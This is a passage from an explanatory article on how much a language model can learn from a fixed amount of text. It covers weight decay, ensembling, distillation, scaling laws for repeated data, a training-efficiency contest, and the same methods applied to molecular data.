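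### More computation on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They took 200 million tokens of web text from DCLM, the same number Patel gives for a person's lifetime up to 18, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with that text and any amount of computing.

With the usual settings, more computing stopped helping fairly soon. A 300-million-parameter model overfitted when it read the text too many times, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula does not account for this because they left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. Kim's team fixed the problem by raising the weight decay to about 30 times its usual value. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token, which is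 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. The team also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. It may work because each model relies on different clues in the text.

| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the usual method would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings, best size and number of readings | 3.75 | 200 million |
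| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 460 million |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best result the researchers obtained, from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much text. With unlimited computing, the saving would be 5.17-fold. They also estimated that the loss would fall to about 1.9 with unlimited text, so unlimited computing on 200 million tokens would achieve less than a third of the reduction from a loss of 3.75 to 1.9. These fits are noisy, but they make it unlikely that size alone separates transformers from people.

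An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one model. To avoid this, Kim's team used eight 300-million-parameter models together to generate new text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for an ordinary model and 3.32 for the eight together. The original text in the mixture seems to have prevented model collapse.

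The largest data saving came from further training a pre-trained model on mathematical text. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 4 billion tokens of this text, together averaged 40.6 on three tests. One copy trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it comes from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, and the 73-billion-token run did not use them.

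Researchers have since written the effect of repeated reading into the scaling formula. Vegesna and colleagues use

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − gain from ensembling

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of readings and N is the size of the model. The first three terms are Chinchilla's. The fourth is the harm from overfitting, which is zero for a single reading and grows with both the number of readings and the size of the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the overfitting term and found that strong weight decay cut it by about 70%. Vegesna and colleagues raise the weight decay as the model and the number of readings grow, and their rules still worked with 16 times as much computing as they had used to fit them. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOPs, the formula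 gives an optimum of over 300 parameters per token, about 7,000 times the Chinchilla figure. That is far beyond anything they trained.

Q Labs also runs a public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb with unlimited computing and time, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. According to *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), within a few weeks ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. A tenfold reduction in text is a lot for a few weeks' work, but the 20-trillion-token model would still need 10,000 times as much text as an 18-year-old.

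Whether the rest of the gap needs closing depends on what the data costs. Patel thinks developers can afford to be very inefficient with text, because they train a model once and spread the expense over billions of uses. English web text is cheap, but data on molecules is expensive because chemists have to make and test each compound to learn its properties. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), also at Q Labs, applied the same recipe of repeated reading to molecules in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*. The model from one training run matched ordinary models that had seen up to 56 times as many different molecules. For DNA and crystal structures, the factor was up to 24.
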